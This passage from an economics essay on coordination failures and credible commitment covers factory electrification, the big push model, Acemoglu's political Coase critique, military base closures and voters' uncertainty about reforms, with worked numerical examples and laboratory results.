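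In *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games* (Riedl, Rohde and Strobel, 2016), people could choose whom they interacted with. High-effort players excluded low-effort players, who then raised their effort. Coordination became fully efficient, and welfare was about 50% higher than when people had no such choice. In *A Road to Efficiency through Communication and Commitment* (Avoyan and Ramos, 2023), players could gradually commit to their announcements before the game began. This raised payoffs more than several kinds of non-binding communication did.

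Devetag and Ortmann conclude that coordination failure is probably the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it, because most of these remedies make an experiment more like ordinary life. Their conclusion seems right for a partnership or a small trade association. It is less convincing for an economy of many thousands of firms, which mostly see only what their own suppliers and competitors are doing and cannot exclude everyone who is slow to change.

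### A big push

In 1989, the economists Kevin Murphy, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny used the same idea to explain why a poor country might fail to industrialize. In their model of a "big push", a factory is profitable only if people in other industries are rich enough to buy its products.

Suppose a country has many industries with 10 workers each, and that people spend their income evenly across all the products. A worker using traditional methods earns $1 by making one unit, which sells for $1. A factory needs 2 workers just to keep it running, but each of its other workers makes 2 units. Factory work is unpleasant, so it pays $1.50. If a factory charged more than $1, the traditional producers would take back the market.

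- If one industry builds a factory, it can sell 10 units, since customers' incomes have hardly changed. It needs 7 workers, who cost $10.50, so it loses $0.50.
- If every industry builds one, each employs all 10 of its workers and makes 16 units. Wages are $15, so each factory earns $1. People can buy all 16 units because they now have $16 to spend.

The lone factory loses money even though it increases the country's output, because its workers spend their higher wages almost entirely on other industries' products. With these numbers, a factory breaks even once half the industries have one. If a government or a large group of investors could get the country past that point, the factories would not need permanent subsidies.

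The gains in this example go to the factories' owners. Workers earn 50% more, but in the model the extra pay only makes up for the unpleasant work. The problem largely disappears if a factory can sell abroad, because its sales then don't depend on local wages.

### How American factories switched to electricity

Factory electrification is the example economists cite most often when a new technology is slow to raise productivity. The economic historian Paul David made the comparison famous in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). The economist Robert Solow had remarked in 1987 that you could see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics, and David replied that electric power had been slow to appear in them too.

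Manufacturers probably first used electric motors to drive machinery in 1883, a year after Thomas Edison began selling electric power. The figures below, for American manufacturing, are from Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983). Both productivity columns are indexes that start at 100 in 1879.

| Year | Electric share of power capacity for machinery | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
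|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Electric motors already supplied more than half of factory power in 1919, but output per hour had risen by only 12% over the previous ten years. It rose by 72% over the next ten, apparently because manufacturers used the later motors very differently from the early ones.

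In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned steel shafts that ran the length of every ceiling. Belts connected the shafts to the machines, which had to stand in rows beneath them. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole plant. The first electric factories simply replaced the engine with a motor. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor turned the shafts for 1,200 looms.

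In the 1890s, some manufacturers began to give each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. They could then switch off one department while another worked, and they typically used 20–25% less coal. But fuel was usually only 0.5–3% of the cost of making a product, so even a large saving made little difference.

The big gains came from "unit drive", in which every machine had its own motor. According to Devine, managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work instead of along a shaft. Roofs no longer had to carry heavy equipment, and removing the belts made room for skylights and overhead cranes. In 1901, the engineer F. B. Crocker summarized reports from manufacturers whose output had often risen by 20–30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. Yet unit drive did not become the most common system until the 1920s.

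David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, calculate that manufacturing output per unit of labor and capital combined grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause. They attribute the change partly to electricity and partly to higher wages. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50–70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade before. This gave employers a strong reason to use labor better just as the new factories made it possible.

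### Why it took forty years

If a factory owner in 1900 would have converted had he known that all the others were about to, he was waiting for them, as in a stag hunt. Otherwise, the delay had some other cause.

David and Wright argue that factories electrified slowly before the 1920s mostly because replacing old plants that still worked well enough was unprofitable. Devine mentions a shoe factory in Maine that was still turning its old shafts with electric motors in 1962. An owner in that position can be right to wait, and the delay may not even be inefficient.

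Electricity was also expensive at first. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) reports that electricity's real price fell by only 1.3% a year from 1892 to 1902, by 6.8% a year over the following decade, and by 10% a year from 1912 to 1920. Engineers also had to learn what motors were good for. In the 1890s most advised against individual motors for all but the largest machines, and some still defended shared motors in 1926.

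Later adopters could skip much of this learning. Japan's factories used borrowed technology, and by 1930 they had moved to electric power more completely than America's. Britain started late, built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and had roughly caught up with the United States by the end of the 1930s.

But some of the waiting was mutual. Power companies could cut prices by building large steam turbines, but these paid off only if many customers bought electricity, and customers were waiting for lower prices. Toolmakers had little reason to design machines around a motor while factories still used shafts, and factories gained less from motors while machines were designed for shafts.

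Individual companies broke much of this deadlock by moving first. In 1905, Detroit Edison offered to lend manufacturers motors and install them for free. By then, several of the largest lathe makers had adapted 30% of their products for unit drive. These companies could expect to profit from the customers they brought over, so they didn't need everyone to agree beforehand. Factories generated the electricity for 64% of their motor capacity in 1909, but by 1919 power companies supplied the electricity for 57% of it.

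### The dispute over the keyboard

People can easily see a bad equilibrium where there isn't one. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), David argued that the QWERTY keyboard survived because typists learned the layout offices used, while offices bought the one typists knew. He cited US Navy experiments in which typists were so much faster on the rival Dvorak keyboard that the switch repaid the cost of retraining them within ten days.

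In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis found serious flaws in the Navy study and reported that August Dvorak, who held the patent on the rival keyboard, had probably been involved in it. In a more careful government test in 1956, typists needed more than 25 days of training on the Dvorak keyboard to regain their old speed. They then improved less than a comparison group given extra training on the ordinary keyboard.

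Liebowitz and Margolis make the stronger case about keyboards. Their evidence doesn't show that people never get stuck with an inferior standard, and the students who ended up at 1 plainly were stuck. But those students could all read the value of the better outcome from a table. Outside the laboratory, anyone who claims an industry is stuck has to show that the alternative is better by more than the cost of switching. They should also explain why no company has found a way to profit from organizing the switch, as Detroit Edison did.

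### Is AI waiting for firms to change?

In recent surveys, business use of AI resembles the early decades of electrification. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

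These answers would make sense if firms have adopted AI without reorganizing work around it, as factories once installed electric motors but kept the old shafts. Light use would explain them equally well, since the executives used AI for only about an hour and a half a week. A Danish study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), slightly supports the first explanation. Chatbots saved users about 3% of their working time on average, and the benefits were larger where employers encouraged their use.

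*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang, Kroff and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence, using Census Bureau data on American manufacturers. Factories that adopted AI became less productive at first, and the losses were concentrated in older businesses. About a third of the loss at older plants came from abandoning established management practices. Among businesses that survived, those that had adopted AI before 2017 later grew faster.

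The data end in 2021, so they are weak evidence of how long firms will need to adapt to the far more capable systems now on sale, but they are some guide to the kind of delay to expect. A manufacturer can reorganize its own plant without waiting for its competitors, so most of this lag seems to come from learning and replacing old methods. If so, persuading all firms to move together would not shorten it much.

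## When nobody can guarantee the promised compensation

The winners from a transition can often afford to compensate the losers. In the packing plant, a payment of $450,000 a year would leave both the owner and the ten workers better off. But the workers would give up their jobs first and collect the money later, and once the machine was running, the owner would gain by stopping the payments. If the two sides have signed a contract, a court can make the owner keep paying. But governments usually pay the compensation for large economic changes, and a court is much less help when the promise comes from a government that can change the law.

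### The claim that politics finds efficient policies

In *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?*, the economist Daron Acemoglu (2002) rejects the political Coase theorem, which implies that the inability to guarantee compensation rarely matters. In the strong form he sets out, any political system will replace a wasteful policy if doing so would be a Pareto improvement. If it would be only a potential Pareto improvement, the winners can share their gains with the losers, or they can lobby and vote for the change. Under the theorem, a country therefore ends up with roughly the best policies for its circumstances, and the balance of power affects only how people divide the gains.

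The economist Donald Wittman argued in *Why Democracies Produce Efficient Results* (1989) that "democratic markets work as well as economic markets". He thought that other economists had greatly exaggerated how little voters know and how easily politicians can ignore their wishes. In *The Myth of Democratic Failure* (1997), he added that nearly all the arguments that markets are efficient apply equally well to democratic politics. On this view, a government that passes up a policy that would make voters richer gives its opponents an easy way to win the next election, much as an overpriced shop attracts competitors.

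Bryan Caplan replied in *From Friedman to Wittman* that Wittman was too quick to accept that voters are rational, because many people hold systematically biased beliefs about economics. Acemoglu's objection would apply even if every voter were well informed.

Acemoglu first argues that the theorem does not fit the facts. If it were true, the policies of poor countries would suit their circumstances, and better policies could not make them much richer. North and South Korea had about the same income per person in 1950, $770 in 1990 dollars, and the North had more heavy industry. By the end of the century, income per person was $12,152 in the South and $1,183 in the North. The North's leaders may have believed in central planning at first, but Acemoglu argues that by the 1980s or 1990s they could see it had failed and kept it because it served their own interests.

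Korea is strong evidence against the claim that every political system finds efficient policies, but weaker evidence against Wittman's argument, which was about democracies.

### A promise of 40 next year

People in power could let the economy grow and then take a share of the gains, yet they sometimes choose wasteful policies instead. Acemoglu argues that they do this because they cannot make binding promises about what they will do later. The state enforces everyone else's contracts, but no outside body can enforce a contract against the people who control the state.

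Suppose a legislature is considering a reform that will take effect next year. The reform will add 100 to most people's incomes and cost one group 30. The group has enough votes to block it this year, so the winners promise to pay the group 40 next year. If they keep the promise, the winners gain 60 and the group gains 10.

Once the reform takes effect next year, the group no longer has a veto. The winners can pay and keep 60, or refuse and keep 100, so they refuse. The group expects this, so it blocks the reform to avoid losing 30, and nobody gains anything. Promising 80 instead of 40 doesn't help, because the winners would then have even more reason to refuse. If the group thinks the winners might pay the 40, it should accept the reform only if it puts the chance above 75%.

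The winners could instead pay the 40 as a lump sum this year. But the group could still campaign next year to repeal the reform, which would save it another 30. It can promise not to campaign, but nobody can enforce that promise either. If the campaign succeeds, the winners will have spent 40 and gained nothing. They should refuse to pay if they think the chance of repeal is above 60%.

The promise of a later payment fails if the group will be weak next year, and the lump sum fails if the group will be strong. If both sides knew which to expect, they could choose the deal that works.

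Acemoglu describes the same two-sided problem between a ruler and his citizens. A ruler who stays in power cannot bind himself to leave people's property alone. If he steps down in return for a pension, the citizens cannot bind themselves to keep paying it. In Acemoglu's model, a binding promise from either side would be enough to produce the efficient outcome.

### Rulers who expect to lose power

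People sometimes keep promises that nobody can enforce, because they want others to trust them in the future. Acemoglu works out when this motive is strong enough. In an example with the structure of his model, farmers who invest fully grow crops worth $100 a year, at a cost of $50 in effort. They can also grow a small hidden crop that the ruler cannot tax, which leaves them $10 after costs. The ruler can therefore take up to $40 a year before the farmers switch to the hidden crop. He could seize the whole $100 harvest, but the farmers would then grow only the hidden crop from that year on.

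If the ruler values a dollar next year at 90 cents today, taking $40 every year is worth $400 to him, so he leaves the rest of the $100 harvest alone. But if he has a 50% chance of losing power each year, taking $40 a year is worth only about $73, and he seizes the whole harvest. The two choices are worth the same to him when the chance is one in three.

Whether a secure dictator can make more credible promises depends on why rulers lose power. In another version of the model, citizens can try to remove a ruler who has broken his promise. The more likely they are to succeed, the easier it is to sustain full investment. The risk of losing office therefore makes a promise more credible if breaking the promise increases that risk. Otherwise, the risk makes the promise less credible, because a government that expects to lose the next election whatever it does has little reason to protect its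 reputation.

### Cheap electricity and expensive milk

The usual explanation for wasteful policies comes from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a small group with a lot at stake organizes more easily than a large group whose members each have little to gain. Stiglitz considers this incomplete, because it doesn't explain why plans fail when they harm nobody or compensate those they do harm. His 1998 lecture offers four other explanations:

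- **Commitment:** A government cannot promise that it, or its successors, will keep a policy.
- **Bargaining:** Political negotiations never really end, so groups turn down good deals in the hope of better ones, as businesses did over the cleanup of toxic waste.
- **Destructive competition:** Only one side can win an election, so a party may block a useful bill to deny its opponents a success.
- **Uncertainty:** People often can't tell what a change will do, and they suspect that any proposal from an opponent will come at their expense.

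Stiglitz's main example of the first is the failed plan to let private firms add capacity at public dams. The plan, a small part of the Clinton administration's program on global warming, would have raised money for the budget, replaced some coal power with cheaper hydropower and reduced carbon emissions.

Existing customers paid a low price that roughly covered the cost of producing the dams' power, so they could say they were only paying what it cost. If private firms sold power from the same dams at the market price, everyone would see how large a subsidy these customers received. The subsidy would then be harder to defend, and a promise to continue it would be even less believable.

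Stiglitz doubts that publicity alone would have ended the subsidy. The government publishes the cost of its tax breaks every year, yet even the worst of them survive, including those for ethanol and corporate jets. He also questions whether reducing a subsidy makes the government more likely to abolish it later. But the customers had little to gain from the plan, so even a small risk of losing cheap power could have been reason enough to oppose it.

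Stiglitz's second example is the elaborate set of American government rules that keeps the price of milk well above the competitive level. He calls the arrangement a cartel, although supporters who wanted to expand it called their proposal "self-help". He considers the cost to the public huge and says that poor children are hit especially hard, because high prices use up much of the value of federal food aid and school-lunch subsidies.

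The government could abolish the rules and pay dairy farmers more than they lost. But annual payments would be far more visible than a high milk price, and therefore easier to cut, and the farmers would probably not believe a promise to continue them. A single payment worth all their future cartel profits would remove that risk, but the industry could not promise never to lobby for the cartel again.

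The milk case shows how both deals in the two-period example can fail at once. Farmers might be too weak to defend a visible payment but still strong enough to bring back price rules that few voters understand. Stiglitz doesn't report that anyone offered farmers such a deal, so this explanation of why it would fail is untested. The dams are better evidence because the administration made a real proposal and it failed.

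### A laboratory test

In *The Political Coase Theorem*, Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas (2014) tested Acemoglu's argument with 160 students at an Argentine university. They paired each "ruler" with a "citizen", although the instructions called them only player 1 and player 2. The citizen chose one of five levels of effort, from 0 to 1. The two players' payoffs added up to 1 point with no effort and 2.5 points with full effort. A point was worth about $5.

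The ruler promised a tax before the citizen chose how hard to work. The computer then either enforced the promise or let the ruler set a new tax of up to all the citizen's income. The ruler could also give up the power to tax in return for a payment promised by the citizen. The researchers varied the chance that the computer would enforce each promise. Students played two practice rounds and four for money, always in the same role and under the same conditions, which gave 80 paid games for each version.

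| Which promises were binding | Total points, predicted | Total points, actual | Rulers who gave up power, predicted | Rulers who gave up power, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither player's | 1.00 | 1.51 | 0 of 80 | 8 of 80 |
| The ruler's, with a 25% chance | 1.88 | 1.53 | 0 of 80 | 3 of 80 |
| The ruler's, with a 75% chance | 2.50 | 1.96 | 0 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
| The citizen's, always | 2.50 | 2.01 | 80 of 80 | 41 of 80 |

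The main prediction held. Together, the players earned 0.43 to 0.50 points more in the last two versions than in the first two, an increase of roughly 30%. Most of the gain went to whoever could make the binding promise. Compared with the version without binding promises, rulers gained about 0.30 points and citizens 0.15 with a 75% chance of enforcement. When the citizen's promise was binding, citizens gained 0.33 and rulers 0.17.

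Several of the theory's other predictions were also wrong. It predicted that citizens would not work at all without binding promises, but their average effort was 0.32. The researchers suggest that some citizens were being generous to their rulers. When the ruler's promise had a 75% chance of enforcement, the theory predicted full effort, but citizens' effort was only 0.62. Raising the chance of enforcement from zero to 25% should have nearly doubled the total, but it had no significant effect.

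In the last version, almost half the rulers refused to give up power, even though the citizen's promise was certain to hold. Their choice seems sensible, because they had been offered an average of 0.74 points and earned 1.02 by keeping the power to tax. In the theory, a ruler who refused would earn only 0.5, because the citizen would stop working. The rulers who accepted had better offers, averaging 1.19, and the total in those games was 2.48, almost the maximum.

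Galiani and colleagues conclude that making promises slightly more credible may not improve outcomes, which would weaken the case for gradual reform. They may be reading too much into one comparison among students playing for small sums, but their conclusion fits the two-period example. If the group needs to be 75% sure of its payment, raising its confidence from zero to 25% changes nothing. The experiment also doesn't show how a government could make its promises binding, since a computer did this in the laboratory.

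### An all-or-nothing vote on military bases

The process Congress used to close military bases after 1988 is one of the clearest political substitutes for that computer. Most members may agree that the country has too many bases, but each wants to keep the ones in their own district. They could promise to give up their own bases if everyone else did the same, but each could still seek a local exception.

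A 1977 law required long studies before any major military base closure, and opponents could challenge the studies in court. Twight reports in *Institutional Underpinnings of Parochialism* that no major base closed between 1977 and 1988, although the Defense Department had recommended hundreds of closures and reorganizations. The potential savings were as much as $2–5 billion a year.

In 1988 Congress let an independent commission choose which military bases to close. According to *Excess Military Infrastructure and the Base Realignment and Closure (BRAC) Process* (Tilghman, 2025), the commission drew up one list, which the president could accept or reject. If he accepted it, the closures went ahead unless Congress rejected the entire list within 45 days. Members could not save a local base without saving all the others on the list.

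Congress authorized five such rounds between 1988 and 2005, and they closed 121 major bases, according to *The Political Economy of Military Base Redevelopment*. The end of the Cold War probably explains some of these closures, because the military needed fewer bases. But the first round came before the Berlin Wall fell. The Defense Department asked for another round in each of its budgets for 2013 through 2018, and Congress refused every time. Without the special procedure, large closures seem politically very difficult even when the military wants them.

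The financial gains are less certain than the closures. Tilghman reports that the five rounds had cost $64.5 billion by 2020, about 50% more than the commissions first estimated. The Defense Department has claimed savings of $12 billion a year, but government auditors doubt that the figure is still valid.

The commission could bind Congress only for as long as Congress chose to use it. Political scientist Kenneth Mayer judges in *The Limits of Delegation* that it worked well at least until the 1995 round. The authority expired in 2006, and since then members have gone back to defending individual facilities. Kime (2026) reports in *Draft defense bill would halt cuts, closures of military health facilities* that House members tried in June 2026 to stop closures and cuts at military hospitals and clinics.

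The procedure also did not guarantee that anyone would compensate the towns that lost their bases. Congress later amended the law several times to help them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Military Base Closures*, many of these towns seemed to be replacing the lost jobs, "but by no means all". The commission got the bases closed, but who gained depended partly on where people lived.

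### Constitutions and shareholders

A constitution can make a promise more credible because it is harder to change than an ordinary law. The best-known example is England after the revolution of 1688, which the economic historian Douglass North and the political scientist Barry Weingast studied in 1989. According to Galiani and colleagues' summary of their argument, the king could not borrow before the revolution because nobody could make him repay, so he raised money in wasteful ways such as selling monopolies. Afterwards, Parliament controlled spending and the king could no longer dismiss judges at will. Parliament's supporters had also overthrown two kings within living memory, which gave later kings a reason to cooperate.

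North and Weingast's main evidence is that government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to almost £17 million in 1697, as lenders began to trust the state. But Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found in 2006 that interest rates on that debt stayed high for several decades. The new rules seem to have helped the government borrow, but they did not immediately convince lenders.

Some constitutions also guarantee compensation directly. In the United States, the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. A farmer can rely on this if the government builds a highway across her field, but a worker who loses her job to a machine or an import can't, because the law doesn't treat the job as her property.

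However, Stiglitz points out that rules that are hard to reverse can block later Pareto improvements, and that a rule which once served a good purpose may become an obstacle when the world changes.

Another approach is to give many people a stake in the policy. When the British government sold state-owned companies in the 1980s, it offered some of the shares to the public at less than their market value. Stiglitz cites John Vickers and George Yarrow's argument that the government did this to create a large group of voters who would resist any attempt to take the companies back.

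The Labour government elected in 1997 left most of these companies in private hands, but the party had largely given up on nationalization by then, so it is hard to say how much broad share ownership influenced the decision. Labour also imposed a one-time tax of about £5 billion on the privatized utilities, arguing in part that the previous government had sold them too cheaply. So even if broad ownership helped prevent renationalization, it did not protect all of the shareholders' gains.

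### Giving people the vote

Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson have argued that rich elites extended the vote to make a promise credible. Suppose a country's poor threaten a revolution. The rich could offer them higher wages or food subsidies, but the threat will fade when the crowds go home, and the rich could then withdraw the concessions. The poor know this, so the offer may not stop them. If the rich give them the vote instead, the poor can help set taxes and spending in later years, when they can no longer revolt.

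In the two-period example, this would mean letting the group that loses 30 decide next year whether the winners pay. That group would choose to be paid, so it could safely accept the reform this year. Extending the vote transfers the commitment problem to the winners, who now need some assurance that the group won't take much more than 40. A rich elite will accept that only if it fears a revolution more than it fears the new voters.

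Some historical evidence supports this account. Earl Grey, the prime minister who led Britain's 1832 expansion of the vote, said he wanted reform to prevent a revolution. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found in 2015 that districts near the farmworkers' riots of 1830–31 were more likely to elect supporters of reform. But the new law gave the vote mainly to middle-class men, and most of the farmworkers who had rioted still could not vote.

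The evidence that democracy then redistributes income is mixed. In *Democracy, Redistribution, and Inequality* (2015), Acemoglu, Robinson and two colleagues compared countries over several decades. They found that becoming a democracy substantially raises tax revenue as a share of national income, but found no consistent effect on inequality. Governments may spend the extra money on the middle class, or the rich may keep much of their influence in other ways.

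The vote also protects a large group's compensation better than a small group's. If a transition harms most of the population, those people can vote to compensate themselves and keep the payments going. Ten workers harmed at a packing plant have only ten votes, so their compensation depends on people who would save money by ending it.

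## When voters cannot tell whether they will gain

The ten workers at the packing plant knew that the machine would cost them money, but when a transition affects a whole economy, many people can't tell beforehand whether they will gain or lose. *Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991) shows that this uncertainty alone can make voters reject a reform that most of them would later be glad to have. The paper is about tariffs, but its argument applies to any change whose winners and losers are hard to identify in advance.

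### Sixty winners and a lost vote

In their example, with the amounts converted into dollars, 100 people vote on a tariff cut that would raise the incomes of 60 of them by $2,000 a year each and lower the incomes of the other 40 by the same amount. Total income would rise by $40,000 a year, so the cut is a potential Pareto improvement.

Forty of the winners already work in export industries and know they will gain. The other 60 voters work in tariff-protected industries. They know that 20 of them will gain by moving to the export industries and that 40 will lose, but nobody knows which. Each therefore expects to lose $667 on average (⅓ × $2,000 − ⅔ × $2,000), and the cut fails 60 to 40.

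| What voters know | What workers in protected industries expect | Votes for the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly who will gain | 20 expect +$2,000 and 40 expect −$2,000 | 60 |
| That all 40 export workers and 20 others will gain | −$667 each | 40 |
| Only that 60 of the 100 voters will gain | +$400 each | 100 |

The average result is bad enough to put these voters off even if they aren't afraid of risk. They also aren't making a mistake, since all of them can know that 60 people will gain and that a majority would support the cut once it was in place.

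The last row shows that uncertainty does no harm here if everyone shares it equally. The cut fails when the export workers know they will gain, because each of the other 60 people then has only a one-in-three chance of gaining. The export workers stand to gain a lot, but they have only 40 votes. Fernandez and Rodrik acknowledge that their result depends on votes not reflecting the strength of people's preferences. If lobbying could turn that strength into policy at no cost, every reform that raised total income would go through.

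Waiting for better information can make agreement harder. *Voting behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Ginzburg, 2024) models a committee in which two factions must both approve a project and gradually learn which of them it would benefit. They approve it only while they are still unsure enough about who would gain, and a deadline often helps them agree.

### A rejected reform teaches voters nothing

Uncertainty can also get a reform adopted that most people will regret. In Fernandez and Rodrik's second example, only 10 of the 100 voters know that they will gain. Of the other 90, 20 will gain $3,000 each and 70 will lose about $670. Each of the 90 expects to gain about $150 on average, so everyone votes in favor. Afterwards, 70 people discover that they have lost, and if they get a second vote they will repeal the reform. (They would also be giving up a gain in total income of about $43,000, slightly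 more than the tariff cut offered.)

In a single vote, then, uncertainty can help or hurt a reform's chances. Over repeated votes it hurts them, because voters who adopt a reform find out how it affects them and can reverse it, while those who reject one learn nothing new. The 60 workers in protected industries would face the same odds the next year and vote the same way. Fernandez and Rodrik call the result a status quo bias, meaning that existing policies survive more often than they would if people knew how a change would affect them.

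The prospect of repeal can strengthen this bias. A course that costs $3,000 and raises a worker's pay by $2,000 a year is worth taking if the reform lasts two years, but not if it lasts one. People who expect a reform to be temporary may therefore vote against it, even though they would have accepted a permanent one.

### Businesses that changed their minds

Fernandez and Rodrik point to trade reforms in Taiwan and South Korea in the early 1960s, Chile in the 1970s and Turkey in the 1980s. Authoritarian governments imposed these reforms against the wishes of business, which later became the reforms' strongest defender. Beforehand, it was hard to predict which industries and entrepreneurs would do well.

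Rodrik (1992) gives another reason why people might care so much about their own position. In *The Rush to Free Trade in the Developing World*, he estimates that trade reform typically shifts about five dollars between groups for every dollar it adds to total income. In the tariff example, the figure is only two dollars.

His account of Chile fits the argument less well. In the first years of the reform, a falling currency protected industrialists there. They did not complain much until after 1979, when the currency was rising in real terms and imports were becoming harder to compete with. Their complaints seem to have followed actual losses more than uncertainty about future ones.

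The other cases are suggestive at best. Fernandez and Rodrik chose prominent reforms that lasted, and businesses may have kept opposing other reforms until governments abandoned them. Also, a company that has rebuilt itself around exports will defend open trade no matter why it opposed open trade earlier.

### What Ciccone's reply leaves standing

In a 2004 reply, also titled *Resistance to Reform*, the economist Antonio Ciccone argues that the bias exists only if voters repeal every reform they would have rejected with full information. They do so in the two examples above, where each person's gain or loss is fixed. But in Fernandez and Rodrik's full model of trade, workers respond to a reform by changing industries, and voters can end up keeping a reform they would have rejected with full information.

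Suppose a reform will last two years unless voters repeal it after the first. While it lasts, export jobs pay $2,000 a year more than the wage everyone earns now, and jobs in protected industries pay $1,000 less. Workers can move to the export industries, but moving would cost some much more than others.

| Group | Voters | Cost of moving | Result over two years | Vote if they know their cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
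| Already in export industries | 20 | None | +$4,000 | For |
| Can move cheaply | 25 | $1,000 | +$3,000 | For |
| Can move at a high cost | 40 | $5,000 | −$1,000 | Against |
| Cannot move | 15 | – | −$2,000 | Against |

In this example, uncertainty produces a lasting reform that informed voters would have rejected. If everyone knows their own cost of moving, the reform fails by 55 votes to 45. If the 80 workers in protected industries know how costs vary among them but not their own, each expects to gain about $60, and all of them vote in favor. Forty then learn that moving will cost them $5,000, but they move anyway because they would lose even more by staying. By the time of the second vote they have already paid, and repeal would cost them $2,000 in wages, so they vote to keep the reform, and only 15 people want to repeal it.

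This depends on what people expect. If the 40 workers think voters will repeal the reform, they won't move, and they will then vote for repeal. Ciccone notes that the trade model can have several equilibria for this reason, much like the stag hunt.

He also describes a version in which the bias does exist. Moving is free, but workers learn how productive they are in the new industry only by working there. Because they spent nothing on moving, they use the second vote to repeal any reform that informed voters would have rejected. Uncertainty can still block a reform that informed voters would have kept.

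Even in this version, uncertainty also blocks reforms that do more harm than good. An earlier draft, Ciccone (2001), illustrates this with a case in which all voters are equally uncertain. Suppose a policy would give 60 people $1,000 each and cost 40 people $2,000 each, a net loss of $20,000. It would pass by 60 to 40 if voters knew whether they would gain or lose. If they knew only the totals, each would expect to lose $200, and they would reject it unanimously.

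Ciccone's reply refutes the claim that uncertainty generally favors the status quo, but he agrees with the narrower finding that a reform can fail even though it would raise total income and benefit a majority. People usually retrain, move and invest in response to a large economic change, so uncertainty is probably a greater obstacle to starting a transition than to continuing one. Rodrik expected in 1992 that the status quo bias would now help protect the new trade policies.

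### Voting on reform in the laboratory

Paetzel, Sausgruber and Traub (2014), in *Social Preferences and Voting on Reform*, tested both of Fernandez and Rodrik's examples with 320 people in Bremen, Germany. Participants were in groups of five, and each started with 240 points, worth €9.60. A reform would raise the group's total by 20% but leave some members worse off. Each group voted twice, and if a reform passed the first time, members learned how it affected them before voting again. Each version had 16 groups.

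| Version | Passed the first vote | In place after the second vote | Predicted after the second vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority gains, some members uncertain | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Majority gains, everyone certain | 12 | 12 | 16 |
| Majority loses, some members uncertain | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Majority loses, everyone certain | 4 | 3 | 0 |

The first row corresponds to the tariff cut, and the prediction failed badly. A third of the members who faced an uncertain loss voted for the reform, compared with 6% of those in the second version who were certain to lose. Members who were willing, in a separate task, to give up more money to raise the total for others were more likely to support a reform that could hurt them.

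However, the uncertain members expected to lose only 4 points on average, or about 16 cents. People facing the loss of a career might be less generous. Potential losers were also less likely to support the reform if they thought their own vote would decide the result. Paetzel and colleagues take this as a reason to expect more generosity in national elections, where one vote almost never decides the result.

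Another experiment gave Fernandez and Rodrik more support. In *Uncertainty and Resistance to Reform in Laboratory Participation Games*, Cason and Mui (2005) made it costly for people to take part in the decision and found that uncertainty about who would gain did reduce the number of reforms. Together, the two experiments suggest that this uncertainty reduces reform in some settings, but not strongly enough to predict a vote from the expected gains alone.

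### When other people's support is bad news

Uncertain voters may also judge a reform by who supports it. Ali, Mihm and Siga (2025), in *The Political Economy of Zero-Sum Thinking*, show that it can be rational to become wary of a policy because others favor it. In the tariff example, suppose that five of the 20 future winners in protected industries learn that they will gain and start campaigning for the cut. Only 15 of the other 55 workers will gain, so each of the 55 now expects to lose about $910 instead of $667.

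*The Cherry-Picking Trap* (2026), by the same three economists, examines distrust of whoever drafts a proposal. In their main example, a proposer privately sees eight possible policies and offers one. An average policy would benefit both sides, but the responder has only a one-in-four chance of being able to judge the one offered. If she always accepted proposals she couldn't judge, the proposer would too often choose policies that benefited only himself, so she rejects most proposals she can't judge. Although 84% of his proposals would benefit both sides, only 34% pass. Both would do better if he picked the policy at random, or if she could judge it more often.

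Opinion about AI shows a similar divide between people who are confident they will gain and everyone else. In 2024 Pew Research Center surveys, 76% of American AI experts expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public. Among the public, 43% expected AI to harm them and a third were unsure. The surveys don't show the reasons for these answers, but the experts' confidence may do little to reassure people who are unsure.

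### What insurance would change

Insurance could remove everyone's reason to oppose the tariff cut. Suppose the government paid each of the 40 losers $2,000 a year and taxed each of the 60 winners $1,333 to fund it. Each winner would keep $667, and the losers would break even. A worker in a protected industry would then have a one-in-three chance of gaining $667 and no chance of losing, so all 100 people could vote in favor.

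Partial insurance might not change the vote. With the same kind of tax, workers in protected industries expect to gain only if the insurance covers more than three-quarters of a loss. Workers who dislike risk would want more than that. The government would also have to work out who had lost income because of the tariff cut and who would have lost it anyway.

The commitment problem also applies to insurance, as Fernandez and Rodrik mention, because the 60 winners are a majority and could later abolish the payments.

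The export workers could avoid it by paying the workers in protected industries before the vote. Repeal would then be unlikely, since only 40 people would want it. But to cover ten years of expected losses, each export worker would have to pay about $10,000 before gaining anything. The payment would win the vote, but the 40 people who lost from the reform would still be about $1,333 a year worse off than before it.

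## When bargaining over the split delays or kills the deal

In the tariff example, both groups would expect to gain from the cut if each export worker paid between about $10,000 and $20,000. But an export worker willing to pay $18,000 has reason to claim that $11,000 is the limit, and the other side has reason to exaggerate its losses. When both sides hide what they would accept, they may agree late or not at all. Nash's bargaining solution leaves out this problem because it assumes that each side knows the other's preferences.

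### Secrets can cost a sale

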